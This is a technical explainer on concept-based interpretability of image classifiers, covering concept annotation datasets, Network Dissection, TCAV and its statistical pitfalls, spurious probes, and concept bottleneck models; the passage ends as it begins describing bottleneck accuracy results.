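# Explaining and checking deep networks with human-annotated concepts, and the limits for automated robustness assessment

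## What a concept is and how people annotate one

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's prediction in terms that people already use, such as "striped" or "has paws", rather than the raw numbers inside the network. Most early methods depend on people to define those terms by labelling examples of each. These explanations are appealing partly because people can also use them to check predictions. If the features behind a prediction make no sense to a person, that is a reason to distrust the prediction, even if it is correct.

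The usual illustration is a classifier that labels an animal a wolf because there is snow behind it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier of this kind. They picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and fitted a simple statistical model to features from Inception, an existing image network from Google. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. An explanation in terms of concepts could expose the error by showing that the wolf prediction depends on "snow" and not on anything about the animal.

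To test whether explanations help people notice the cue a classifier uses, Ribeiro and his co-authors showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw explanations marking the parts of each photograph that mattered most to the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, and the same students answered both times with no comparison group, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change. The explanations also only marked regions, and the students supplied the word "snow" themselves. For a concept explanation, someone has to supply that word in advance.

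### Layers, scores and gradients

A deep network is a chain of many layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For a photograph, the first list holds the colour values of the pixels. Every layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the result on; training consists of adjusting the weights. The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations. The last layer produces one number per class, the class score (also "logit"), and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A standard formula, softmax, converts scores into probabilities:

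$$p_k = \frac{e^{h_k}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

where $h_k$ is the score of class $k$. Scores of 2.0 for zebra, 1.0 for cat and 0.1 for dog, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

A gradient measures how much a class score changes when the numbers that feed into it change slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the zebra score by 0.02, the gradient for that pixel is 2. One style of explanation uses gradients with respect to the pixels, and another uses gradients with respect to the activations of a layer in the middle of the network.

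A basic saliency map shows the gradient $\partial h_k(x)/\partial x_{a,b}$ of the class score $h_k(x)$ with respect to the pixel at each position $(a,b)$ of the image $x$, usually as a heat map over the picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use a layer's activations instead of the pixels. They find the direction in which the activations move when a concept is present (a concept activation vector) and compute whether the class score rises along it. This gives a single number for a concept such as "striped", rather than thousands for individual pixels.

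The difference matters because a saliency map shows where in a picture the network is sensitive, but not which property there it responds to. A bright patch over a zebra's flank could reflect the stripes, the black and white colouring or the outline of the body. The reader has to guess which, and to guess again for every picture before concluding anything about zebras in general. To test how well people do this, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They then asked 50 online workers to judge from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they rated themselves "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

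Saliency maps can still help people on other tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reports a study with its own husky-and-wolf task in which every saliency method compared helped people more than a control map unrelated to the model. SmoothGrad was one of those methods and also one of the two that Kim's workers saw, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the maps. It may be easier to spot an unexpected cue than to weigh two cues that are both clearly visible.

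### Two conditions, four candidates

In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) observe that the concepts in earlier work are often features that some classes share and others lack, and that people can easily recognise and name.

In a dataset with three classes, zebra, cat and dog, stripes meet both conditions. The first condition describes classes as a whole, so stripes meet it even though tabby cats have them too. Paws also meet both conditions, since cats and dogs have them and zebras do not. In a dataset of only cats and dogs, paws would fail the first condition, and no explanation could use them to tell the classes apart. Whether a property is a useful concept therefore depends on which classes the classifier has to distinguish.

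"Cat-like" is a harder case. It meets both conditions, since cats have the property, dogs and zebras lack it, and people can name it. Yet explaining the prediction "cat" by the animal's cat-likeness only repeats the prediction. Nanda and colleagues make a related point about the concepts they build from class labels, noting that a concept corresponding to a single class may be redundant in a check and can be dropped. But in this dataset stripes also belong to a single class. The difference seems to be that a person can recognise stripes on a shirt without thinking of zebras, whereas nobody can judge "cat-like" without thinking of cats. Neither condition requires this independence from the class, which is arguably what makes a concept explanatory.

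Suppose that photographs of cats and dogs share a fine grain in the fur that the network detects reliably but nobody has a word for. This texture meets the first condition but not the second. A method that relies on human labels will miss it, because nobody can ask an annotator to mark it. Nanda and colleagues deliberately drop the second condition for their machine-checkable concepts so that they don't need annotators.

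Some visual patterns are also easier to name than others. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had workers vote on whether a short description fitted the image patches that most strongly activated a single unit (one channel of a layer). When other people had written the descriptions, 91% of votes were favourable for the last of five layers, where many units respond to objects, compared with 76% to 83% for the earlier layers. People had particular trouble with textures. In one case the human description was "windows" and the automatic match was "chequered", and it is hard to call either wrong.

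A concept is a property of an input that a person can recognise and name. It helps to explain a classifier when some classes share it and others do not. Snow is one example, because in Ribeiro's 20 training photographs it appears in every photograph of a wolf and in none of a husky. The definition does not require a good reason for a concept to belong to a class, so somebody has to judge that separately.

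### Four forms of annotation

People have turned concepts into data in four main ways, and each way keeps some information and throws other information away.

The lightest form of annotation is a folder of example images. To define "curly", Kim and colleagues suggest collecting pictures of hairstyles and textures. To test concepts such as "arms" on the class "dumbbell", they took 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine. Random pictures serve as the contrast. The analyst can define a new concept long after training, and it need not be among the network's classes or in its training data. However, the folder does not mark what in each picture is the concept, so anything else the pictures have in common can become part of it. When Kim and colleagues ranked images of stripes by their similarity to a set of "CEO" photographs, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because of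 suits and ties in the photographs. A folder also does not identify which of the network's ordinary inputs show the concept.

Attributes labelled for each image can record that one bird differs from others of its species. For Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, workers looked at 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and answered 28 questions about each photograph, such as the colour of the belly (15 options). Their answers gave 312 yes-or-no attributes per photograph. Workers could also say how sure they were, and *VL-Taboo* (2022), a later analysis of models that link images and text, keeps only the attributes they marked as "probably" or "definitely" present. Labels can also be graded, as in Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), *Concept Bottleneck Models*, which uses knee x-rays on which radiologists graded ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing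 of the joint space. A "blue belly" label does not show where the belly is, and Wah's team had workers click on 15 body parts in a separate task. Wah and colleagues warn that attributes are more open to error and personal judgement than species names are.

Pixel masks record where a concept appears in an image. Zhou and colleagues merged several existing collections into Broden, a dataset with 1,197 labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, so a point on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Software, not people, assigned the colour names. Masks suit things with edges, but textures and scenes have no obvious outline, and in Broden those labels cover the whole image. The list of labels is also fixed in advance, so, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a unit that responds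 to an understandable concept scores badly if Broden has no label for it.

The fourth form assigns attributes to a whole class. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training images, so they needed descriptions of species rather than of photographs. They took Osherson's table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal, and collected over 30,000 images of those animals. A successor dataset in *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) keeps the table and has 37,322 images. Its 1,645 images of horses all share one row of 85 values. Class-level annotation therefore takes little work, and it can include facts that no photograph shows, such as where an animal lives. However, it cannot record exceptions. If the table lists hooves as an attribute of horses,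 even a close-up of a horse's head is labelled as having hooves. *VL-Taboo* therefore had to use another model to estimate which of a class's attributes were visible in each image.

Researchers can convert labels for each image into labels for each class. Koh and colleagues found the bird attributes too noisy to use directly, so they took a majority vote within each species for each of 112 attributes. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. The vote removes careless answers, but it also removes correct ones, such as a note that a particular crow's wings are out of sight. Afterwards, anyone who knows the species of a training image can look up all its concepts. The x-rays kept their individual labels, so two knees with the same grade of arthritis can have different labels for bone spurs.

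### Three senses of a robust prediction

Researchers who use concepts to check a prediction want to know how robust it is, that is, how far one can rely on it. They use "robust" in at least three senses.

Sometimes they mean that the prediction is likely to be correct. For example, a network is more likely to be right when it labels a sharp photograph "horse" than when it labels a blurred shape that could equally be a deer.

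Sometimes they mean that the prediction would be hard for an adversary to change. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies it. Kim and colleagues made some by using the gradient to shift each pixel slightly in the direction that favoured "zebra". After one such step, the network classified a picture of something else as a zebra, although a person would see no difference.

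The third meaning is stability when the data shift, so that the inputs in use no longer resemble the ones in training. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in an old collection of newsgroup messages, where author names and message headers are strong clues to the topic. It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out messages from the same collection and 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. A second version, trained after they had removed many such clues, reached 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

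A check can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Nanda and colleagues compared their concept-based check with one that accepts a prediction when the network's probability for it, after a standard correction, is high enough. When both checks were set to accept the same share of predictions, the accepted predictions were about equally accurate, but an attacker could get past the probability check with an alteration almost ten times smaller than the concept-based check required.

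For the wolf classifier, correctness conflicts with robustness to distribution shift. Eight of the ten predictions the students saw were right, but the classifier relied on the background for all ten. A check that rejects every "wolf" prediction based on snow would therefore discard correct answers. That is harmful if future photographs resemble the training set, but useful once wolves appear on grass.

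## Finding annotated concepts inside a trained network

A network's activations carry no labels, so to check whether a "wolf" prediction relies on snow, researchers first have to find snow in the activations. They run annotated examples through the trained network and look for a pattern in the activations that correlates with the annotations. Network Dissection compares the activity of single units with pixel masks. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) needs only example images, not pixel masks, to find a direction in the activations of a whole layer. It then measures whether the class score rises along that direction.

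### Matching single units to masks

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measure how well each unit of a convolutional image network detects concepts. For every image, each unit produces a small grid of numbers called its activation map. A high number in the top left of the grid means that the unit responds strongly to something in the top left of the image.

The concepts come from Broden, a labelled dataset with five sources. These are ADE for scenes, objects and parts, Pascal-Context for more objects, Pascal-Part for more parts, OpenSurfaces for materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset. Bau and colleagues combined synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and kept only labels with at least 10 images. The resulting 1,197 labels are unevenly covered, with an average of 38 images per scene label and 1,703 per material label.

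For each unit $k$, Bau and colleagues run all of Broden through the network and collect every number the unit produces, at every position in every image. They then set a threshold $T_k$ that only the highest 0.5% of these numbers exceed. If a unit produces a million numbers, it counts as active at the 5,000 highest. Next they enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold. The result is a mask $M_k(x)$ of where the unit is active in image $x$, which they compare with the human mask $L_c(x)$ for concept $c$:

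$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union, the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Both counts include only images that have some label from the concept's category, so images without texture labels don't lower the score of a unit that responds to stripes. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the label with the highest IoU.

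Suppose the dataset consists of two photographs, each divided into 1,000 squares. The unit is active on 0.5% of the 2,000 squares, or 10. In the first photograph, a dog covers 30 squares and the unit is active on 8, of which 6 lie on the dog, so the union is 30 + 8 − 6 = 32. In the second, a dog covers 20 squares and the unit is active on 2, neither on the dog, so the union is 22. The ratio is 6 / (32 + 22), or about 0.11, and the unit counts as a dog detector.

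A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks because the 0.5% threshold keeps the ratio low. Two regions of equal size reach 0.04 when they share only about 8% of their area, but in the example, even a unit with all 10 active squares on dogs would reach only 10/50, or 0.20. In the longer version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues single out units for buses and aeroplanes as especially good because they exceed 0.25. Bau and colleagues say that a different cut-off changes how many detectors each network has, but not how the networks rank.

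The automatic labels are less reliable than human ones, especially in early layers. In the worker votes mentioned earlier, automatic labels got 71% approval in the last of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and human descriptions got 91%. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. Reliability also depends on the type of concept. For the last layer, Zhou and colleagues report 75% approval for object labels such as "dog" but only 39% for texture labels such as "chequered".

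Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and compute the same predictions, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues later retrained the upper layers and reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on unrotated ones.

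Concepts therefore match single units more often than arbitrary mixtures of units. But the experiment also shows that a lack of matching units is poor evidence that a network lacks a concept, since the rotated layer contained the same information as the original. An analyst who looks only at single units will miss a concept that the network spreads over many of them. The ratio also does not involve the class score, so a unit can match "snow" very well and have no influence on the "wolf" score.

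### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues search over mixtures of units instead. For a concept $C$, such as "striped", the analyst collects a set of example images $P_C$ and a set of random images $N$, and runs both through the network up to a chosen layer $l$. Each image $x$ becomes a list of activations $f_l(x)$. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Such a classifier is a simple probe, with one weight per activation and an offset $b$, and it answers "striped" when

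$$v \cdot f_l(x) + b > 0$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The points where the sum is exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The weights $v$ are perpendicular to that boundary and point towards the concept's side. Scaled to length 1, they are the concept activation vector, or CAV.

The accuracy of this classifier on held-out images roughly shows where in the network a concept becomes available. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours did well throughout the network, while probes for people and objects improved in the higher layers. This fits Network Dissection's finding that colour and texture detectors dominated the lower layers and object detectors appeared mostly in the higher ones.

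The second step brings in the prediction. From layer $l$ onwards, the network is a function $h_{l,k}$ that turns activations into the score of class $k$. If the activations move a small distance $\epsilon$ along the CAV, the score changes by approximately $\epsilon$ times the dot product of the gradient and the CAV:

$$h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) \approx h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) + \epsilon \, \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

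Subtracting the original score, dividing by $\epsilon$ and letting $\epsilon$ shrink to zero gives the directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

Take a layer with only three activations and one photograph of a zebra. Let the gradient of the zebra score be (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and the CAV for "striped" be (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Then

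$$S = 0.4 \times 0.6 + (-0.2) \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

Moving the activations by 0.1 in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score by about 0.032. Increasing the second activation would lower the zebra score, but it doesn't affect this result because the CAV's second component is zero.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ images with positive } S_{C,k,l}}{\text{number of class-}k\text{ images}}$$

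If 46 of 50 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 46/50 = 0.92. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a photograph with a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one with 0.32. A score of 0.92 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 92% of the prediction. Kim and colleagues note that one could also use a measure that includes the size of the sensitivities.

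To find out whether a network distinguishes stripes from similar textures, the analyst can train the probe to separate striped images from dotted and meshed ones instead of from random images. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV and use it in many of their experiments.

### Why one run is not enough

A linear classifier will produce a direction for any two sets of images, even if the "concept" is a random handful of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, each with a new batch of random images as the contrast, and compute a TCAV score from each. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction has no consistent effect. They discarded a high score for "dotted" and the class "zebra" at one layer of GoogLeNet (an image network from Google) because it failed the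 test.

A concept can pass the test even if it matters little. The test compares the average score's distance from 0.5 with the standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is about 0.0045, so an average of only 0.52 lies more than four standard errors from 0.5. That is highly significant, even though the concept raises the class score for barely more than half of the images.

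According to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the CAV converges as the number $N$ of random images grows, with a variance that falls in proportion to $1/N$. The TCAV score may not converge, because it jumps whenever a sensitivity close to zero changes sign. They find that averaging the score over several runs reduces its variance roughly in inverse proportion to the number of runs.

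*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve. Each image contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the steepness. With $\alpha = 5$, a sensitivity of 0.32 contributes about 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.001 contributes about 0.50, whereas both would contribute 1 to the ordinary score. A concept with almost no effect therefore gets a score near 0.5 rather than an arbitrary score.

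*Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that CAVs for the same concept from different layers can give contradictory TCAV scores, perhaps because each layer represents a different component of the concept. Repeated runs within one layer cannot reveal such a contradiction, and someone who reports a single layer may have chosen it because its score supports their conclusion.

### How well TCAV recovers what a network uses

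Many of Kim and colleagues' results agree with common sense. "Red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. CAVs made from only 30 images per concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. This agrees with earlier visualisations of what a network had learned about dumbbells, which included an arm holding one. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

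A score that matches expectations is weak evidence, because an analyst who expects stripes to matter is unlikely to question a score that confirms it. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They wrote captions into the zebra, cab and cucumber photographs and trained four networks that differed in how often the caption was wrong. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" on it. At 30% noise, three in ten captions were a random word instead. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it relied on. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the picture rather than the caption.

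The TCAV scores followed this benchmark closely. For cabs, the networks relied on the picture and the picture concept had the higher score at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks relied sometimes on the caption and sometimes on the picture. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy without captions and the picture concept's TCAV score both rose.

The workers who judged the same question from saliency maps did little better than guessing. They saw two kinds of map, and whenever one kind conveyed the right answer, the other did not. This is not a direct comparison of the two methods, because the workers had to interpret the maps, while nobody tested how well people interpret TCAV scores. The researchers had also chosen the candidate concepts for TCAV in advance, building one CAV for pictures and one for captions. An analyst who never thought to test captions would not have learned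 about their influence from TCAV. A caption is also much easier to separate from a cab than stripes are from the rest of a zebra.

The most practical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and doctors choose one by looking for signs such as microaneurysms or scars from laser treatment. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors associate with it and a low score to an irrelevant one. For level 1, the mild stage, it gave a high score to microaneurysms, as a doctor would expect, but also to HMA, a type of aneurysm more common at level 2.

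The network also often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1. Her reaction shows that a concept score can give an expert something concrete to disagree with, but it does not establish that HMA caused the errors. A high TCAV score for level 1 means that more HMA would raise the level 1 score, whereas the errors are level 2 scores that are too high. Testing whether HMA caused them would require weakening the HMA signal in the activations and seeing whether the errors go away. Retinas with HMA may also differ from other retinas in other ways, in which case the CAV may represent more than HMA.

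### Present, readable and used

The statement "the network called this a fire engine because it is red" combines three claims. The first is that the concept is present, meaning that the picture shows something red, which an annotator can check by looking. The second is that the concept is readable, meaning that a probe can tell from the activations whether the picture shows red. The third is that the concept is used, meaning that the fire-engine score depends on that information. Testing this third claim requires changing the activations or at least computing what a change would do.

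A concept can be present in a photographed scene even when a probe can't read it from the network's activations. For example, if a network converts every photograph to shades of grey before its first layer, a probe can at best guess a fire engine's colour from its shape. Bau and colleagues found something similar in a network trained to add colour to grey pictures. Almost no colour detectors emerged in it because it never received colour as an input.

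A probe can also read a concept that the network does not use in its prediction. For example, a layer might have two activations, one for "ladder" and one for "red", and the fire-engine score might be three times the ladder activation. A probe can read "red" perfectly from the second activation, so the CAV for "red" is (0, 1). The gradient of the score is (3, 0), because the score does not depend on the second activation. The sensitivity is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and repainting the engine would not change the prediction.

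Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. One additional token gathers information from the whole image and produces the final answer. In the last layers, probes could read the number of shapes with over 90% accuracy from the tokens of patches that contained a shape. To test whether the network used this information, Huang and Chang ran it on two images with different counts and copied a shape's token from one run into the other, which is called activation patching. Copying the token in the last layers had no effect on the answer.

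In the middle layers the pattern was reversed. Probes read the count poorly from the shapes' tokens, but copying a token from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though the token belonged to a shape that appeared in the same place in both pictures. Poor probe results therefore don't prove that a layer is unimportant. The experiment used one network and 20 pairs of artificial images, so it shows that what probes can read can differ from what the network uses, but not how often this happens.

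Studies of language models suggest that the gap extends beyond counting shapes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that uses a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. The researchers split the activations into many simpler features, then removed some to see how the model's answers changed. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly. For such reasons, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, does not count probing alone as an explanation of how a network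 computes its output.

TCAV goes further than a probe because its score uses the gradient, but the gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose the zebra score rises steadily from 0 to 3 as a stripe signal rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 3. A zebra photograph with a signal of 2 has a gradient of zero, so its sensitivity to stripes is also zero, even though removing the stripes would lower the score from 3 to 0. For that photograph, TCAV would miss a concept that the prediction depends on completely.

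A positive sensitivity to stripes means that more stripes would raise the network's zebra score, which can be true even when no stripes are visible, as when a zebra is standing behind a bush. Anyone who wants to check a single prediction therefore needs separate evidence that the concept is present. Kim and colleagues suggest that unusual TCAV scores could serve as an alarm for adversarial inputs, but this would compare the scores with those usual for a class, not test what the picture shows.

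### When an accurate probe has found something else

This analysis assumes that the probe has learned the right concept. A probe for "red" trained mostly on pictures of fire engines can separate them from random pictures by detecting ladders. In the example with two activations, such a probe might have the CAV (0.6, 0.8), a mixture of ladder and red. The gradient is still (3, 0), so the sensitivity is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 instead of 0. It is positive for every picture, so the TCAV score for "red" is 1.0 in a network whose output does not depend on colour. Repeating the analysis 500 times would not expose the mistake, because each run uses different random pictures but the same concept examples.

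In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how common this is. They took ResNet50, a widely used image network, and 148 object concepts from Broden, such as "dog", "car" and "building". For each concept they trained a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, and tested it on another 100 of each. The average accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

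They then built a second probe for each concept without using any picture of it. They ran the original probe on further images that did not contain the object and collected 50 false positives, such as pictures without a horse that the probe classified as "horse". They trained the second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without the object. On the real task, it recognised the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, keeping about three quarters of the original probe's advantage over guessing.

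The two probes also pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.62. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, by which they mean features that help predict the concept but are not necessary for it.

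The design probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The second probe learned from images that the first had misclassified, so the two were bound to be somewhat similar. Some of those images may also share real parts with the concept, as a lorry shares wheels with a car, and it is debatable whether wheels are a spurious feature of cars. Still, the figures show that a probe can reach 81% accuracy when it has learned mostly what tends to appear alongside an object.

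A more direct test cut the objects out of the test images and placed them on random backgrounds. In a separate set of runs, the accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 0.829 to 0.551, barely above chance. Part of the drop may come from the composite images looking odd, but some other kinds of probe lost much less accuracy. The table below shows four kinds, each in an ordinary and a pooled version. The last column gives the share of the positive evidence for a concept that came from inside the object's mask.

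| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Evidence inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference of averages | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Mask-trained | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Classifier and mask-trained, mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Difference of averages, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| Mask-trained, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |
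| Classifier and mask-trained, mixed, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 |

Kim and colleagues use a classifier as the probe. A second kind of probe subtracts the average activations of images without the concept from those of images with it. A mask-trained probe learns to predict the human-annotated pixel mask, so it has to find features where the object is. Pooling sums each unit's activation map before training, so the probe has one weight per unit instead of a separate weight for every position.

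Pooling seems to be the easiest remedy, since it needs no further annotation and improved all three measures for three of the four kinds of probe. For the mask-trained probe, it improved both accuracies but slightly reduced the evidence inside the mask. Pooling may help because a probe with fewer weights is less likely to fit accidental patterns in the data. For instance, many of the "building" probes gave weight to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor picture, and pooled probes did this less.

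Masks help more with random backgrounds, but the mask-trained probes were much less accurate on ordinary images. They also tended to pick up textures, such as shiny metal for "car", whereas the classifier responded to wheels and roads. Training them requires a mask for every image, which images from a search engine don't come with, and masks make no sense for a concept without a location, such as "grayscale". Mixing a mask-trained CAV with an ordinary one gave a compromise between the two.

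Another proposal is to remove the unwanted part of a CAV. If $v$ is the original CAV and $u$ is the CAV of the probe that learned only from mistakes, both of length 1, the corrected vector is

$$v' = v - (u \cdot v)\,u$$

In the fire-engine example, the mistakes would be pictures of ladders on vehicles that are not red, so $u$ = (1, 0). The corrected vector is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), which points only towards "red", and the sensitivity drops back to 0. In a real network, $u$ may also contain part of the concept, so the separation is unlikely to be this clean. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show for "car" that the correction makes roads and vegetation less prominent in images generated from the CAV, but they leave a proper evaluation to future work. They add that the correction is worthwhile only if it works better than training the probe on more misleading images as counterexamples.

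They also recommend that researchers stop choosing layers by probe accuracy and instead report measures such as those in the last two columns of the table, along with pictures of what each CAV responds to. More training data generally helped the classifiers but not the probes that subtract averages, because a few counterexamples hardly change an average.

The CAVs from these flawed probes still carried some information. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ResNet50 classes, the scores were around 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes, whichever kind of probe they used. A CAV may thus be good enough to show that dogs matter more to "beagle" than to "teapot", but it is much less suited to showing whether a "wolf" prediction depends on snow or on the pale sky and bare trees that often accompany it. Even the best probe in the table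 reached only 0.607 on random backgrounds, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think full agreement with the intended concept may be impossible where a layer does not represent that concept as a single direction.

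## Models that must predict annotated concepts first

Researchers use probes to look for concepts in networks that were not trained to represent them, and the probes often detect something else. Koh and colleagues instead train networks to predict a list of annotated concepts first, then predict the class from those concepts alone. They call these networks concept bottleneck models. Given a knee x-ray, the model first estimates findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then grades the arthritis from those estimates. A radiologist who disagrees with the bone spur estimate can change it and see how the grade changes.

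The idea dates from before deep networks dominated image recognition. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used describable attributes to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues used their class-level table to identify animals. Networks trained to predict the class directly from the image soon became more accurate than both, and many researchers concluded that they had to choose between accuracy and using concepts. Koh and colleagues asked whether that was still true.

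### Two functions and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, $g$, turns an input $x$ into $k$ predicted concept values $\hat{c}$, and the second, $f$, turns those values into a prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

To build such a model, Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept. They then train each unit to match its annotated concept. The model needs annotations only during training, because afterwards it predicts the concepts itself.

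Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Let $L_Y$ be the loss for the class and $L_C$ the sum of the losses for all the concepts. There are three ways to combine the two.

In an independent bottleneck, $g$ learns to predict the annotators' concepts and $f$ learns to predict the class from those same annotations. The two meet only after training, when $f$ has to work with the imperfect output of $g$:

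$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big) \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x^{(i)}), c^{(i)}\big)$$

A sequential bottleneck trains $g$ in the same way, then trains $f$ on the concepts that $g$ predicts, so $f$ can adapt to its typical mistakes:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big)$$

A joint bottleneck trains both functions at once on a weighted sum:

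$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda L_C\big(g(x^{(i)}), c^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much concept accuracy can be lost in training for a better class prediction. Suppose a change to $g$ would lower the class loss by 0.05 and raise the concept loss by 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum rises by 0.45, so training avoids the change. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the sum falls by 0.045, so training makes the change and the concept predictions get worse. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

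### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

The x-ray dataset has 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, and each data point shows one knee at one visit. Radiologists had graded 18 findings besides the overall severity, and Koh and colleagues kept the 10 that were common enough to learn. The bird data are the 11,788 photographs and 112 majority-vote attributes described earlier.

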